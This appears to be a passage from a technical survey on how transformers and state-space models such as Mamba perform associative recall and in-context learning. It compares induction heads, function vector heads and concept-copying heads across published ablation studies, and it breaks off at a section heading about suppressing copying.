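A transformer keeps the keys and values of every token it has read, so its memory grows with the text. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps only a state, a block of numbers whose size never changes. State-space models are a family of recurrent networks in which the new state depends linearly on the old one. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, write the state Z and the output Y at position i as

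Zᵢ = AᵢZᵢ₋₁ + BᵢXᵢ

Yᵢ = CᵢZᵢ + DᵢXᵢ

where X is the input. A determines how much of the old state survives, B what the network writes into the state, and C what it reads out. D passes the input straight through. In Mamba, a widely studied state-space model, these matrices depend on the current token.

Such a state can serve as a lookup table. Suppose that for every pair of a key k and a value v, the network adds the matrix v kᵀ to its state H. It can then look up a query q by multiplication:

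H q = Σₙ vₙ (kₙ · q)

If the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, every term vanishes except the one whose key equals q, and the output is exactly the right value. But giving each of 50,000 tokens a key at right angles to all the others requires vectors with at least 50,000 dimensions. Practical models use far fewer dimensions, so the keys overlap slightly and each stored pair adds a little noise to every output.

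Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, calculated how much a simplified, linear Mamba layer can store. With embeddings of length D, a state size of N and a vocabulary of V tokens, the probability of recalling one of F stored pairs is approximately

p ≈ Φ(√(ND/F) − √(2 ln V))

when F is large, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 98% recall requires ND to be about 45 times the number of pairs. For 1,000 tokens, the factor is 33. Doubling the number of pairs therefore doubles the memory required, while a larger vocabulary adds little. Koren and colleagues also proved that any recurrent model with a fixed state needs a number of bits at least proportional to F log V. Simplified models trained on the task followed the predicted curve closely, and full Mamba models did so after an adjustment to one constant.

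### Recall as a design test

Designers of recurrent models had reason to test this ability directly. In associative recall, a model reads a sequence such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" and must answer "3". Koren and colleagues trace the test to a 2016 paper, before induction heads were described. Induction heads later explained how transformers could pass it. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) treats "induction" as another name for the task, and lists the papers on H3 (2022), Hyena (2023) and Mamba (2023) among those that used it.

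*Zoology* (2023), by a different group including Simran Arora, made the test harder by putting several queries in each sequence and enlarging the vocabulary from about 50 tokens to about 8,000. Koren and colleagues cite it for finding that recall correlates strongly with language-modelling performance. Recall tests also informed the design of Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention. A short convolution mixes each position's vector with those of a few preceding positions.

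A high score on this test shows only the behaviour, not the mechanism behind it, and a low score may reflect poor training. Okpekpe and Orvieto compared architectures in more than 3,000 training runs. Two-layer attention models solved the task over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena failed at most learning rates but came close to perfect recall at a few, which an ordinary learning-rate search could miss. A well-tuned Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its width, although *Zoology* had argued that recurrent models need a width roughly equal to the sequence length. Part of the apparent gap in ability was therefore due to difficulty in training.

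Pretrained Mamba models also learn from examples in the prompt. *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (2024) found that a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba was on par with the transformers GPT-J and Pythia in few-shot accuracy on simple language tasks, and close to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. But *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes Mamba as often poor at in-context learning and at retrieval from long contexts. Neither result shows how Mamba uses the context.

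### Where the network joins key and value

Arora and colleagues tested for the algorithm itself. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 32 pairs, then corrupted the key that the query asked about. In the example above, the model would see another token instead of the first "C" and have no basis for answering "3". They then took the activation at one position in the uncorrupted run and inserted it into the corrupted run at the input to the second layer. If inserting the activation at the value "3" restores the answer, the first layer must already have copied the key there, as a previous-token head does. If the answer returns only when the activation is inserted at the final query, the first layer has already completed the lookup.

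The table gives the probability of the right answer, in per cent, for models of width 256.

| Architecture | Uncorrupted | Key corrupted | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

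Attention and Based use the two-step algorithm, although in Based a short convolution replaces the previous-token head. Mamba, Hyena and DeltaNet (another recurrent design) seemed to retrieve the value directly in a single layer. Results from one-layer models supported this reading. Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy with one layer and 91.25% with two, while one-layer attention and Based failed.

But each Mamba layer contains a short convolution of its own, which by default covers the current position and the three before it. When Arora and colleagues shortened this span to two positions, Mamba still solved the task, but it failed when they shortened the span to one or removed the convolution. They then repeated the restoration test on the convolution's output inside the layers. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to any useful degree, the first layer's convolution carried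 the key to the position of the next key, one place after the value. The state-space part handled only the retrieval. Both steps took place within one layer, and the researchers concluded that Mamba performs induction after all.

### How much the definition matters

That conclusion depends on a loose definition of induction. Arora and colleagues first tested for induction by checking whether the answer was restored at the value's position, and Mamba failed. It passed when they broadened the definition to include any process that associates a key with its value and then retrieves the value. Mamba has no attention heads, so the definition used for transformers would exclude it.

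The looser definition risks being trivial, because any network that solves the task must connect keys with values somehow. It does exclude some networks if it requires the connection to exist before the query arrives. For example, the circuit that Olsson and colleagues suspected in GPT-2 finds the earlier A only when the current A appears, then moves one position forward. It doesn't connect keys with values in advance, yet its second head would count as an induction head by its behaviour. So a model can meet either definition without meeting the other.

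Weights give a more exact comparison than the word "induction". In the circuit that Koren and colleagues propose for simplified Mamba, the output at position t, before the compression of tokens into shorter vectors, is

yₜ = Σⱼ xⱼ (xⱼ₋₁ · xₜ)

The layer compares the current token with the one before each stored token, and copies the stored token if they match. Elhage and colleagues found the same computation in two-layer transformers, except that theirs included a softmax. Here the convolution supplies the preceding token, xⱼ₋₁. The effective weights of a simplified Mamba trained on the task had this structure almost exactly. A layer with only a state and a two-position convolution recalled almost perfectly, but failed completely without the convolution. A two-position convolution cannot reach from the next key back to the previous one, so this network must join each key and value at the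 value's position. Going through the next key is therefore not essential to the algorithm.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found the same detour in the language model Mamba-130M. They compared prompts of the form "A B … A" with versions in which they had changed A or B, and swapped activations along particular paths through the network. One layer's state had by far the largest effect on the prediction of B. The information entered that state one position after B, where the short convolution had combined A and B. They describe their comparison with transformers as qualitative and could not explain why the information entered one position late. Still, their result is the most direct evidence that a recurrent language model uses a similar algorithm, because Mamba-130M was trained on ordinary text rather than specifically on recall.

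They also compared features, using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations into more interpretable parts. For each feature of the transformer Pythia-160M, they found the most strongly correlated feature in Mamba. These correlations averaged 0.74, barely below the 0.76 between two Pythia models trained with different random seeds, so most of the dissimilarity between Mamba and Pythia also appears between two transformers. The evidence for universality is broader for features than for the induction circuit, which they traced in only one Mamba model.

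Mamba can also learn recall without its short convolution. It did so on a second task from Arora and colleagues, in which sequences have a tree structure, so a key and its value need not be next to each other. When Mamba learned this task without convolutions, restoring the activation at the value restored most of its performance. It had learned a two-layer algorithm like a transformer's, with the state-space part of the first layer associating the key with its value.

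The studies disagree about ordinary recall. Arora and colleagues found that Mamba fails without its convolution, but Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a one-layer Mamba still reached 98% without it, compared with 99% with it. The two groups used different versions of the task and tuned their models differently, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. The matrix A may be able to replace the convolution. It depends on the current token, so a value can affect how much of the preceding key's entry survives in the state. Koren and colleagues removed this dependence from their simplified layer, so that layer's failure does not rule out this mechanism in a full Mamba.

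### A loss bump without recall

If the onset is abrupt because parts must develop together, a short convolution should make it less abrupt. Even with random weights, a convolution mixes in the previous token, so one of the parts is partly in place from the start. Smeared keys had a similar effect in 2022. But if the network still has to learn several other parts, the change could remain abrupt.

Okpekpe and Orvieto followed the training of one-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens with 16 pairs. Hyena's accuracy rose steadily as its loss fell. The attention model's test loss stayed nearly constant until a sudden bump, then settled again, but its accuracy hardly changed. In their comparison of one-layer architectures, plain attention reached only 2% accuracy.

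They hypothesized that during the bump the attention layer began to form induction heads but could not complete them without a second layer. They did not report attention patterns or prefix-matching scores that would test this. The model may instead have learned to guess among the values in the context, as Reddy's network did before it learned to copy. With 16 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192, guessing would lower the loss from 9.01 to 2.77 nats but give an accuracy of only about 6%. Guessing would also explain why, according to Okpekpe and Orvieto, one-layer attention recalled about one pair per sequence in every setting, since a model that answers N queries by choosing at random among N values gets one right on average.

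A loss bump alone therefore doesn't show that a model has a working induction circuit, and the loss curve of a new architecture can't show when induction begins without a test of recall. This doesn't directly undermine the 2022 study, because Olsson and colleagues also measured heads and the token-loss difference, and their one-layer language models had no bump.

Mamba's loss curve is hard to classify. The paper's text reports a significant bump in a one-layer Mamba that solves the task, but the caption to the curves describes its dynamics as smooth. If the text is right, a model can show a bump and succeed at recall with only one layer, so a bump would be a poor sign of composition between layers.

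Adding a convolution to the one-layer attention model raised its accuracy from 2% to 99%. A convolution on the keys alone, which closely resembles smeared keys, had the same effect. As the account of induction would predict, a convolution on the queries alone did not help. A convolution on the values alone also gave 99%, which is harder to explain because, if the convolution looks only backwards, the value vector at a key's position still lacks the token that follows. Okpekpe and Orvieto do not explain how the model solves the task in this case.

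### Onset in recurrent language models

None of these studies tracked induction through the training of a recurrent language model. The closest comparison is Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. For each of six random seeds, they trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a model with the recurrent architecture RWKV on the same text in the same order. Each model had 130 to 169 million parameters. They saved 73 snapshots of each run, which they believed were the first available training snapshots of Mamba and RWKV.

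The predictions of all three architectures first resembled overall word frequencies, then the frequencies of word pairs, and then those of longer sequences. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities from any two of these models had a correlation of at least 0.93. The architectures could plausibly learn other abilities in a similar order too.

However, the result does not show that induction appeared at the same time or as abruptly. Michaelov and colleagues calculated word frequencies from the training data, whereas an induction head uses what followed a word earlier in the same context. They tested words in single sentences, which offer few repeated sequences to copy. Two models could agree closely on these words and still differ in how well they continue repeated text.

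The same snapshots could support a direct test. Each run covered about 2.1 billion tokens, while the GPT-2 models of Aoyama and Wilcox formed induction heads after about 64 million. Researchers could measure accuracy on repeated random tokens and the token-loss difference without identifying any heads. If both rose together in the transformer but separately or gradually in Mamba and RWKV, the behaviour would generalize without the phase change.

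Timing and abruptness also vary among standard attention models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compared the formation of induction with that of attention sinks, in which heads place much of their attention on the first token. In models with about a billion parameters trained on DCLM, the two formed at token counts that differed by a factor of 10 to 20. The paper describes one as a gradual ramp and the other as a sharp jump, and induction appears to be the gradual one. The abrupt phase change reported in 2022 may therefore not occur in every transformer or on every dataset.

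### Grown and looped transformers

Other modifications keep attention but change how the layers are built. A depth-grown transformer starts with a few layers and duplicates some of them during training, and the copies then develop independently. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers more than once to each input. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared both with a standard 36-layer model of 3 billion parameters. All three were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The looped model had 28 separate layers but repeated eight of them, so it also applied 36 layers in total.

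Induction heads formed in all three. In the grown model, the researchers traced the twelve heads with the highest final prefix-matching scores back through the duplications to only four heads in the original four-layer network. Two of the four already had high scores before the first duplication, and ten of the twelve descended from those two. Early duplications lowered the average score of the strongest heads, but it soon recovered. The number of induction heads in a finished model therefore doesn't show how many times the mechanism arose independently during training.

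The grown and looped models had larger token-loss differences than the standard model, but this partly reflects worse predictions early in the context. The grown model's loss was higher than the standard model's until around the 1,000th token, well past the 500th token, where the usual measure ends. After that, its loss was lower. The looped model's loss was higher throughout the context. The token-loss difference correctly measures these models' stronger dependence on context, but it would be misleading as a measure of their overall ability.

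Kapl and colleagues also trained small models on labelled handwritten characters. When the labels changed with every sequence, so that memorizing them was useless, the grown and looped models learned to use the context earlier than a standard 12-layer model. A standard four-layer model also learned this earlier than the 12-layer one. The grown model had only four layers for its first 50,000 steps, so its early advantage may come from being shallow at that stage rather than from growth itself.

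The researchers tested whether induction heads mattered by ablating them in the 3-billion-parameter models. They ranked heads by prefix-matching score, excluded the strongest function vector heads, which carry a representation of the task, and replaced the outputs of the selected heads with their averages. When they ablated a large enough share of heads, both few-shot performance and the token-loss difference fell more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. In all three models, the token-loss difference fell more when they removed induction heads, while few-shot performance fell more when they removed function vector heads. Building a transformer's depth by growing or looping therefore increased its reliance on induction heads but did not make them the main source of few-shot ability.

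## From 2023: Function vectors and the heads behind few-shot learning

Olsson and colleagues had one direct argument connecting induction heads to few-shot learning. They argued that repeating an arbitrary sequence is already a simple form of it. Testing whether induction heads account for most few-shot accuracy required removing them from larger models and running those models on few-shot tasks. The first results suggested that they do, but a comparison with the function vector heads that Kapl and colleagues later used in their ablations suggested that they don't.

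### Induction heads in a 66-billion-parameter model

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, looked for the parts of OPT-66B that matter for 14 language tasks, such as question answering and commonsense reasoning. OPT-66B is an openly released model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. Removing that many heads one at a time would have taken too much computation, so they estimated the importance of each head from a gradient:

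importance(h) = average of |Aₕ · ∂L/∂Aₕ|

Here Aₕ is the head's output and L is the log-likelihood of the right answer. The product estimates how much L would change if the output shrank to zero. They then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important, and average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone.

To see where induction heads stood in this ranking, they added up the prefix-matching scores of the heads that remained after each step. Removing the first 20% of heads reduced the total by less than the roughly 20% expected if the scores were unrelated to importance, and the steep decline began only after 40%. Heads that mattered for few-shot prompts also tended to have higher prefix-matching scores than heads that mattered for prompts without examples. Copying scores fell steadily from the first step, so even unimportant heads can copy.

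This evidence is correlational, because Bansal and colleagues didn't remove the induction heads as a group. The heads with high prefix-matching scores were all in the upper half of the network, and the important heads clustered in the middle layers, so part of the overlap could just reflect which layers the heads are in. The researchers concluded that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but that other heads can too.

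### Removing induction heads on few-shot tasks

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran the missing ablation on two openly released models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score on random tokens, then mean-ablated the top 1% or 3%, which is about 10 or 31 heads in Llama-3-8B. For comparison, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers.

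They designed several tasks where a model's general knowledge is of little use. In one, the model had to label "X H X H" as "Foo" because its letters alternate, and a random string such as "Z E W F" as "Bar". In another, the label depended on the categories of two words: a fruit followed by an animal got one label, and a piece of furniture followed by a profession got another. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ten examples for the letters and twenty for the word pairs.

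| Task and model | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, two labels, Llama-3-8B | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Letters, two labels, InternLM2-20B | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, four labels, Llama-3-8B | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| Word pairs, four labels, InternLM2-20B | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

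Removing about ten heads from Llama-3-8B therefore eliminated most of its advantage over guessing on the letter task. For ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When the task was to tell subjective from objective sentences, removing the top 1% of heads from the Llama model reduced this gain by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. In sentiment analysis the reduction was 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. One task, hate-speech detection, did not fit the pattern.

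They also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. On the letter task, blocking this pattern in the top 1% of Llama's heads lowered accuracy to 65.3%, almost as low as removing the heads did. In InternLM2-20B, blocking it in the top 3% hurt performance more than removing the heads, perhaps because a blocked head still writes to the residual stream, but with information from the wrong tokens. Crosbie and Shutova concluded that these heads work by induction. But the blocking also stopped the heads from reading the labels of the solved examples when the model was about to answer, which would impair any head that uses those labels, whether or not it works by induction. They acknowledged that their experiments could not show whether other mechanisms also contribute.

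All these tasks are extractive, at least in the sense that the right label normally appears among the examples and the model can copy it. A prompt such as "big → small, early → late, hot →" doesn't contain its answer, "cold", so some other part of the model has to work out that the task is to give opposites.

### A vector that represents a task

In 2023, two groups found that models represent such a task as a vector, which researchers can extract from one run and insert into another. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started by recording what each attention head writes at the last token of a few-shot prompt. For each task t, they averaged the output of head h over many prompts to get ā(h, t). They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the output of one head at a time with its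 average from the proper prompts. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer:

score(h) = average of [P(answer | shuffled prompt, output of h replaced by ā(h, t)) − P(answer | shuffled prompt)]

The score is an average over tasks and prompts, and a function vector head is one with a high score. Todd and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, and added up their average outputs for a task to get that task's function vector. They then added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

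The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation from English to French.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

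These figures include only questions the model could answer when given ten proper examples, so they show how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. The vectors also worked in sentences unlike few-shot prompts. When GPT-J continued a sentence beginning 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector increased the share of completions containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

The vector does not contain the answer. It had much less effect when Todd and colleagues inserted it in a late layer, which suggests that later layers must still use it to find the answer. It also can't be a fixed shift from each word to its opposite, because a shift that turned "hot" into "cold" would have to be reversed to turn "cold" into "hot".

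*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) used the whole residual stream at the last token instead of the outputs of selected heads. The researchers gave the model examples followed by a dummy query such as "plum", copied the vector from a middle layer, and inserted it into a run that contained only the real query, such as "corn". In seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this preserved about 80–90% of normal few-shot accuracy over 18 tasks, while the models reached only 10–20% without examples or a vector. When the examples demonstrated one task and the inserted vector came from another, the output mostly matched the vector's task. For example, when the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from a capitalizing task, the output was the capital letter 77% of the time.

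Neither group explained how the model computes the vector from the examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the examples, but still describes the mechanism as poorly understood.

Function vector heads may overlap with induction heads. The ten heads in GPT-J attended mostly to the answers in the examples. An induction head would do this too, because every earlier answer follows the same separator that ends the prompt. Some of the ten, however, did not behave like induction heads on other text with repeated tokens. Even so, ablating induction heads might also remove some function vector heads, and Crosbie and Shutova had not checked for this.

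### Comparing the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied induction heads and function vector heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Seven were Pythia models, four were versions of GPT-2, and the largest was Llama 2 7B. They gave every head a prefix-matching score and a function vector score like that of Todd and colleagues. They classed the top 2% of each model's heads by prefix-matching score as induction heads, and the top 2% by function vector score as function vector heads.

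In seven of the models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, 5–15% of the induction heads were also function vector heads. The largest models have 1,024 heads, so each group, being the top 2%, contains about 20, and an overlap of 5–15% would be one to three heads. Chance would give less than one on average. The smallest model has 48 heads, so each group contains only about one, and a lack of overlap there would be weak evidence that the groups are distinct.

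The two scores are still related. In most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix-matching score, and induction heads had similarly high function vector scores. Many heads in one group therefore fall just outside the other.

Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured few-shot accuracy with ten examples, averaged over 19 tasks separate from the 26 they had used to score the heads. Removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. Removing function vector heads lowered it further, especially in the larger models. The effects of the two ablations became more alike as the researchers removed more heads, because larger ablations of induction heads also removed function vector heads with high prefix-matching scores. For example,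 a function vector head at the 95th percentile for prefix matching is left in place when they remove the top 2% of induction heads, but not when they remove the top 10%.

They then repeated the ablations with what they call exclusion. When they removed either induction heads or function vector heads, they spared the top 2% of the other type.

| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
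| Induction heads, none spared | Larger than for random heads |
| Function vector heads, none spared | Larger still, especially in larger models |
| Induction heads, sparing function vector heads | Close to random above 1 billion parameters |
| Function vector heads, sparing induction heads | Still large |

In the 70-million-parameter model, the two groups had similar effects, but the gap widened with model size. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that function vector heads drive few-shot learning, and that earlier studies had attributed to induction heads the effects of a few heads that belong to both groups. This goes against the strong claim of 2022 in larger models, where that claim had the least evidence.

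### Does the control spare the heads that matter?

The control may be flawed. The function vector score measures how much a head's output helps the model answer few-shot prompts, so sparing the heads with the highest scores spares heads already known to help. Suppose a model has 20 strong induction heads, but only two of them help with few-shot tasks. Those two will have high function vector scores, so the control will spare them. Ablating the other 18 will then have no effect, and induction heads will look useless even though two of them are essential.

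The small overlap limits this objection. In the seven models where no head is in both groups, removing the top 1% or 2% of induction heads removes the same heads with or without the control. A difference can appear only further down the ranking, where prefix matching is weaker. In the other five models, the control exempts at most 15% of the top 2% from removal. So the control mostly doesn't exclude the strongest induction heads, although one or two shared heads could still matter a great deal.

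The control mainly spares heads with moderately high prefix-matching scores. Whether these are induction heads depends on the definition. They are weak at matching random tokens, but a head that matches words by meaning could be too. The control is therefore good evidence against literal copying as the main mechanism of few-shot learning, but much weaker evidence against induction in the broader sense that Olsson and colleagues proposed.

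The comparison with random heads also has a problem. Yin and Steinhardt say only that these heads were randomly sampled. If they sampled from the whole model, removing a random 20% of its 1,024 heads would remove about four of the top 20 function vector heads, while the controlled ablation removes none. Equal damage from both ablations would then suggest that the induction heads contribute something. The bias is small when only 2% of heads are removed, since a random sample of that size includes fewer than one of the 20 on average. A fairer comparison would draw the random heads from outside the function vector group. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) did something similar with heads that encode which hidden pattern a sequence follows. Its random sample excluded heads that encoded the pattern even moderately well.

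Ranking heads by prefix matching alone could also hide opposing effects. Some of the highest-scoring heads may suppress the token they attend to, as a few heads studied in 2022 did. Removing these together with ordinary induction heads could leave accuracy unchanged, even though both kinds affect it.

Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found such a cancellation among candidate function vector heads. The models had to infer a rule about pairs of numbers from four examples and choose between two labels. In Pythia-410M, removing eight heads that supported the right label reduced its advantage in log probability by 0.25 nats. Removing six heads that opposed it increased the advantage by 0.29 nats, and removing all fourteen had almost no effect. Removing the opposing heads improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of three models and two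 kinds of rule. However, Pythia-410M was right only 54.6% of the time before any heads were removed, barely better than guessing, and heads may not cancel to the same degree on tasks that a model does well.

Sparing heads that are both induction heads and function vector heads does not fully explain why Crosbie and Shutova found such large effects. They removed about ten heads, and accuracy fell by 31.6 percentage points. If Llama-3-8B resembles the models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, only one or two of those ten would also be function vector heads. For the shared heads to explain the drop, each would need to have a very large effect on accuracy, or Llama-3-8B would need to have more of them.

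The choice of tasks is a likelier explanation. Crosbie and Shutova used tasks in which the model can copy a label from the examples. Yin and Steinhardt list 45 tasks, 32 abstractive and 13 extractive, and their main results average over a mixture of the two. The division isn't strict, since they count sentiment analysis as abstractive although its labels normally appear in the examples. Induction heads could be essential for copying "Foo" but almost irrelevant for producing "cold". Repeating the controlled ablation on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks would test this.

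### Why the two measures disagree

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts, with the same heads spared. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. For few-shot accuracy, they had found the reverse. They think their conclusion differs from the 2022 one mainly because of the choice of measure. In models of up to about 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head didn't affect the token-loss difference much more than removing random heads did. That is surprising, since induction heads had produced most of it in the small attention-only models of 2022.

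Kapl and colleagues found the same split in their ablations. They also measured how much the loss rose at each position in a 4,096-token context when they removed 9% of the heads. Beyond the first few tokens, removing function vector heads hurt early predictions more than removing induction heads did. The damage from removing function vector heads then largely levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position.

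The token-loss difference misses any increase in loss that is the same at both positions. Suppose removing function vector heads raises the loss by 0.20 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, while removing induction heads raises it by 0.05 nats at the 50th and 0.15 nats at the 500th. Removing function vector heads then hurts both predictions more, but it leaves the token-loss difference unchanged, while removing induction heads reduces it by 0.10 nats.

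Kapl and colleagues saw something like this in their standard model. Removing function vector heads hurt predictions of late tokens more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. A head can therefore account for much of the token-loss difference without being the most useful for predicting late tokens. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important than function vector heads for late tokens.

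The ablations show that loss by position and few-shot accuracy can depend on different heads. Evidence about the token-loss difference therefore isn't enough to show what few-shot accuracy depends on, even if the two tend to improve together from one model to the next.

### Heads that change roles during training

Yin and Steinhardt followed both kinds of head through eight snapshots of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, after roughly 2 billion of the approximately 300 billion training tokens. Function vector heads appeared at about step 16,000, after roughly 34 billion tokens. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply and then levelled off or declined slightly, while function vector scores kept rising gradually until the end of training.

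Few-shot accuracy began to improve around the time induction heads appeared, well before function vector heads were noticeable. Induction heads may therefore contribute to few-shot learning early in training, even if removing them from the finished model has little effect. The researchers had only eight snapshots, so they could not date these changes precisely, and they did not test the idea by ablating heads in the early snapshots.

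Many heads with high function vector scores at the end of training had started with high prefix-matching scores, which later declined. The researchers found no heads that changed in the other direction. This is partly because induction heads appear before function vector heads, but a function vector head could still have become an induction head later in training.

The first of their two conjectures is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads, and that the model replaces the simpler mechanism once it has learned the better one. This fits the change of roles and the small effect of removing pure induction heads, but it doesn't explain why some function vector heads have low prefix-matching scores throughout training.

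The second conjecture is that function vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. Their prefix-matching scores would then decline because their attention is split among more functions, even though they still perform induction. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing function vector heads hurts few-shot accuracy even when the top induction heads are left in place. They argue that if the combination with induction were essential, heads that do little induction should matter less.

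This objection is weaker than it looks, because the control leaves only the top 2% of induction heads intact. A function vector head at the 90th percentile for prefix matching is still ablated, and it may use some induction. But most heads have very low prefix-matching scores, so the 90th percentile may not be high in absolute terms. Observing training isn't enough to decide between the conjectures. Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop, and later experiments that suppressed copying addressed a closely related question.

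### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The abstract heads of 2022 were selected examples. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) systematically searched four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for heads that copy meanings. They used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a model may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word is due to appear again, a head that copies one token at a time should help to predict "w", while a head that copies the whole word should already carry information about "ax".

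They placed such a word after a sequence of random tokens, then repeated the sequence, stopping where the word should come next. They recorded each head's output at that point and inserted it into a run in which the earlier copy of the sequence, including the word, had been replaced with other tokens. The head's concept copying score is how much this raised the probability of the word's second token, "ax", once the model had been given the first, "w". For the token copying score, they used random tokens instead of words and measured the increase in the probability of the first one.

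The highest-scoring token heads and concept heads were mostly different heads. Token heads attended to the next token, as ordinary induction heads do, while concept heads attended to the end of the next word. When the next word was "windowpane", for instance, token heads attended to "window" and concept heads to "ane", its last token. Earlier research had found that models often gather information about a whole word at its last token.

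Feucht and colleagues tested what the heads do by giving a model a list of ten words and the start of a second list to complete. The second list repeated the first, translated it, or gave synonyms or antonyms. Llama 2 7B could no longer copy nonsense after its token heads were ablated, but it could still translate. Ablating concept heads damaged its ability to translate and to give synonyms and antonyms, but not its ability to copy nonsense. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, since either kind of head is enough. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 behaved similarly, but the results of removing token heads from Pythia were less clear.

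When the researchers removed 32 token heads from Llama 2 and asked it to copy a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. Llama 3, after the same treatment, rewrote a Python loop as a shorter, equivalent expression.

Concept heads differ from function vector heads, although the two scores are weakly correlated and the same head ranked first for both in each of the Llama models. To separate their roles, the researchers copied head outputs from a prompt for translating a Spanish word into Italian to a prompt for translating a different Japanese word into Chinese. When they copied the outputs of 80 concept heads, Llama 2 tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese. In a similar experiment with other languages, copying the outputs of function vector heads changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. Translation therefore seems to need function vector heads for the task and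 concept heads for the word's meaning.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a circuit structured like the one for induction, but which carries an operation instead of a word. The prompts contained sums whose answers were one too high, such as "2 + 2 = 5", and the models had to continue the pattern. With 16 examples, the main model reached 86% accuracy. Several heads in the circuit each contributed a different part of the instruction to add one.

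These results support the general idea, proposed in 2022, that models look up an earlier item by its role or meaning and carry over what they find. They give less support to the claim that induction heads do this. Olsson and colleagues had suggested that the heads that copy random tokens also do the abstract matching, but Feucht and colleagues found little overlap between the best token heads and the best concept heads, and no correlation between token and concept scores.

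The separation between token heads and concept heads isn't complete. One of the best token heads in Llama 2 also attended to the ends of words, and some concept heads in OLMo 2 scored high on token copying earlier in training. The translation head of 2022 copied random tokens only weakly, so it might not rank high as a token head. The word-pair experiments of Crosbie and Shutova are also evidence for the original suggestion. In the version with two labels, they left out examples that shared a word with the query, such as "mango monkey" when the query was "mango shark", so matching identical words couldn't help in choosing the label. Removing the top 3% of heads by prefix matching still lowered Llama's accuracy with ten examples from 99.4% to 69.4%, while removing random heads lowered it only to 98.3%. Some heads that pass the random-token test therefore seem to contribute to matching by category,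 unless a few shared function vector heads caused most of the drop.

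## From 2025: Training language models with copying suppressed

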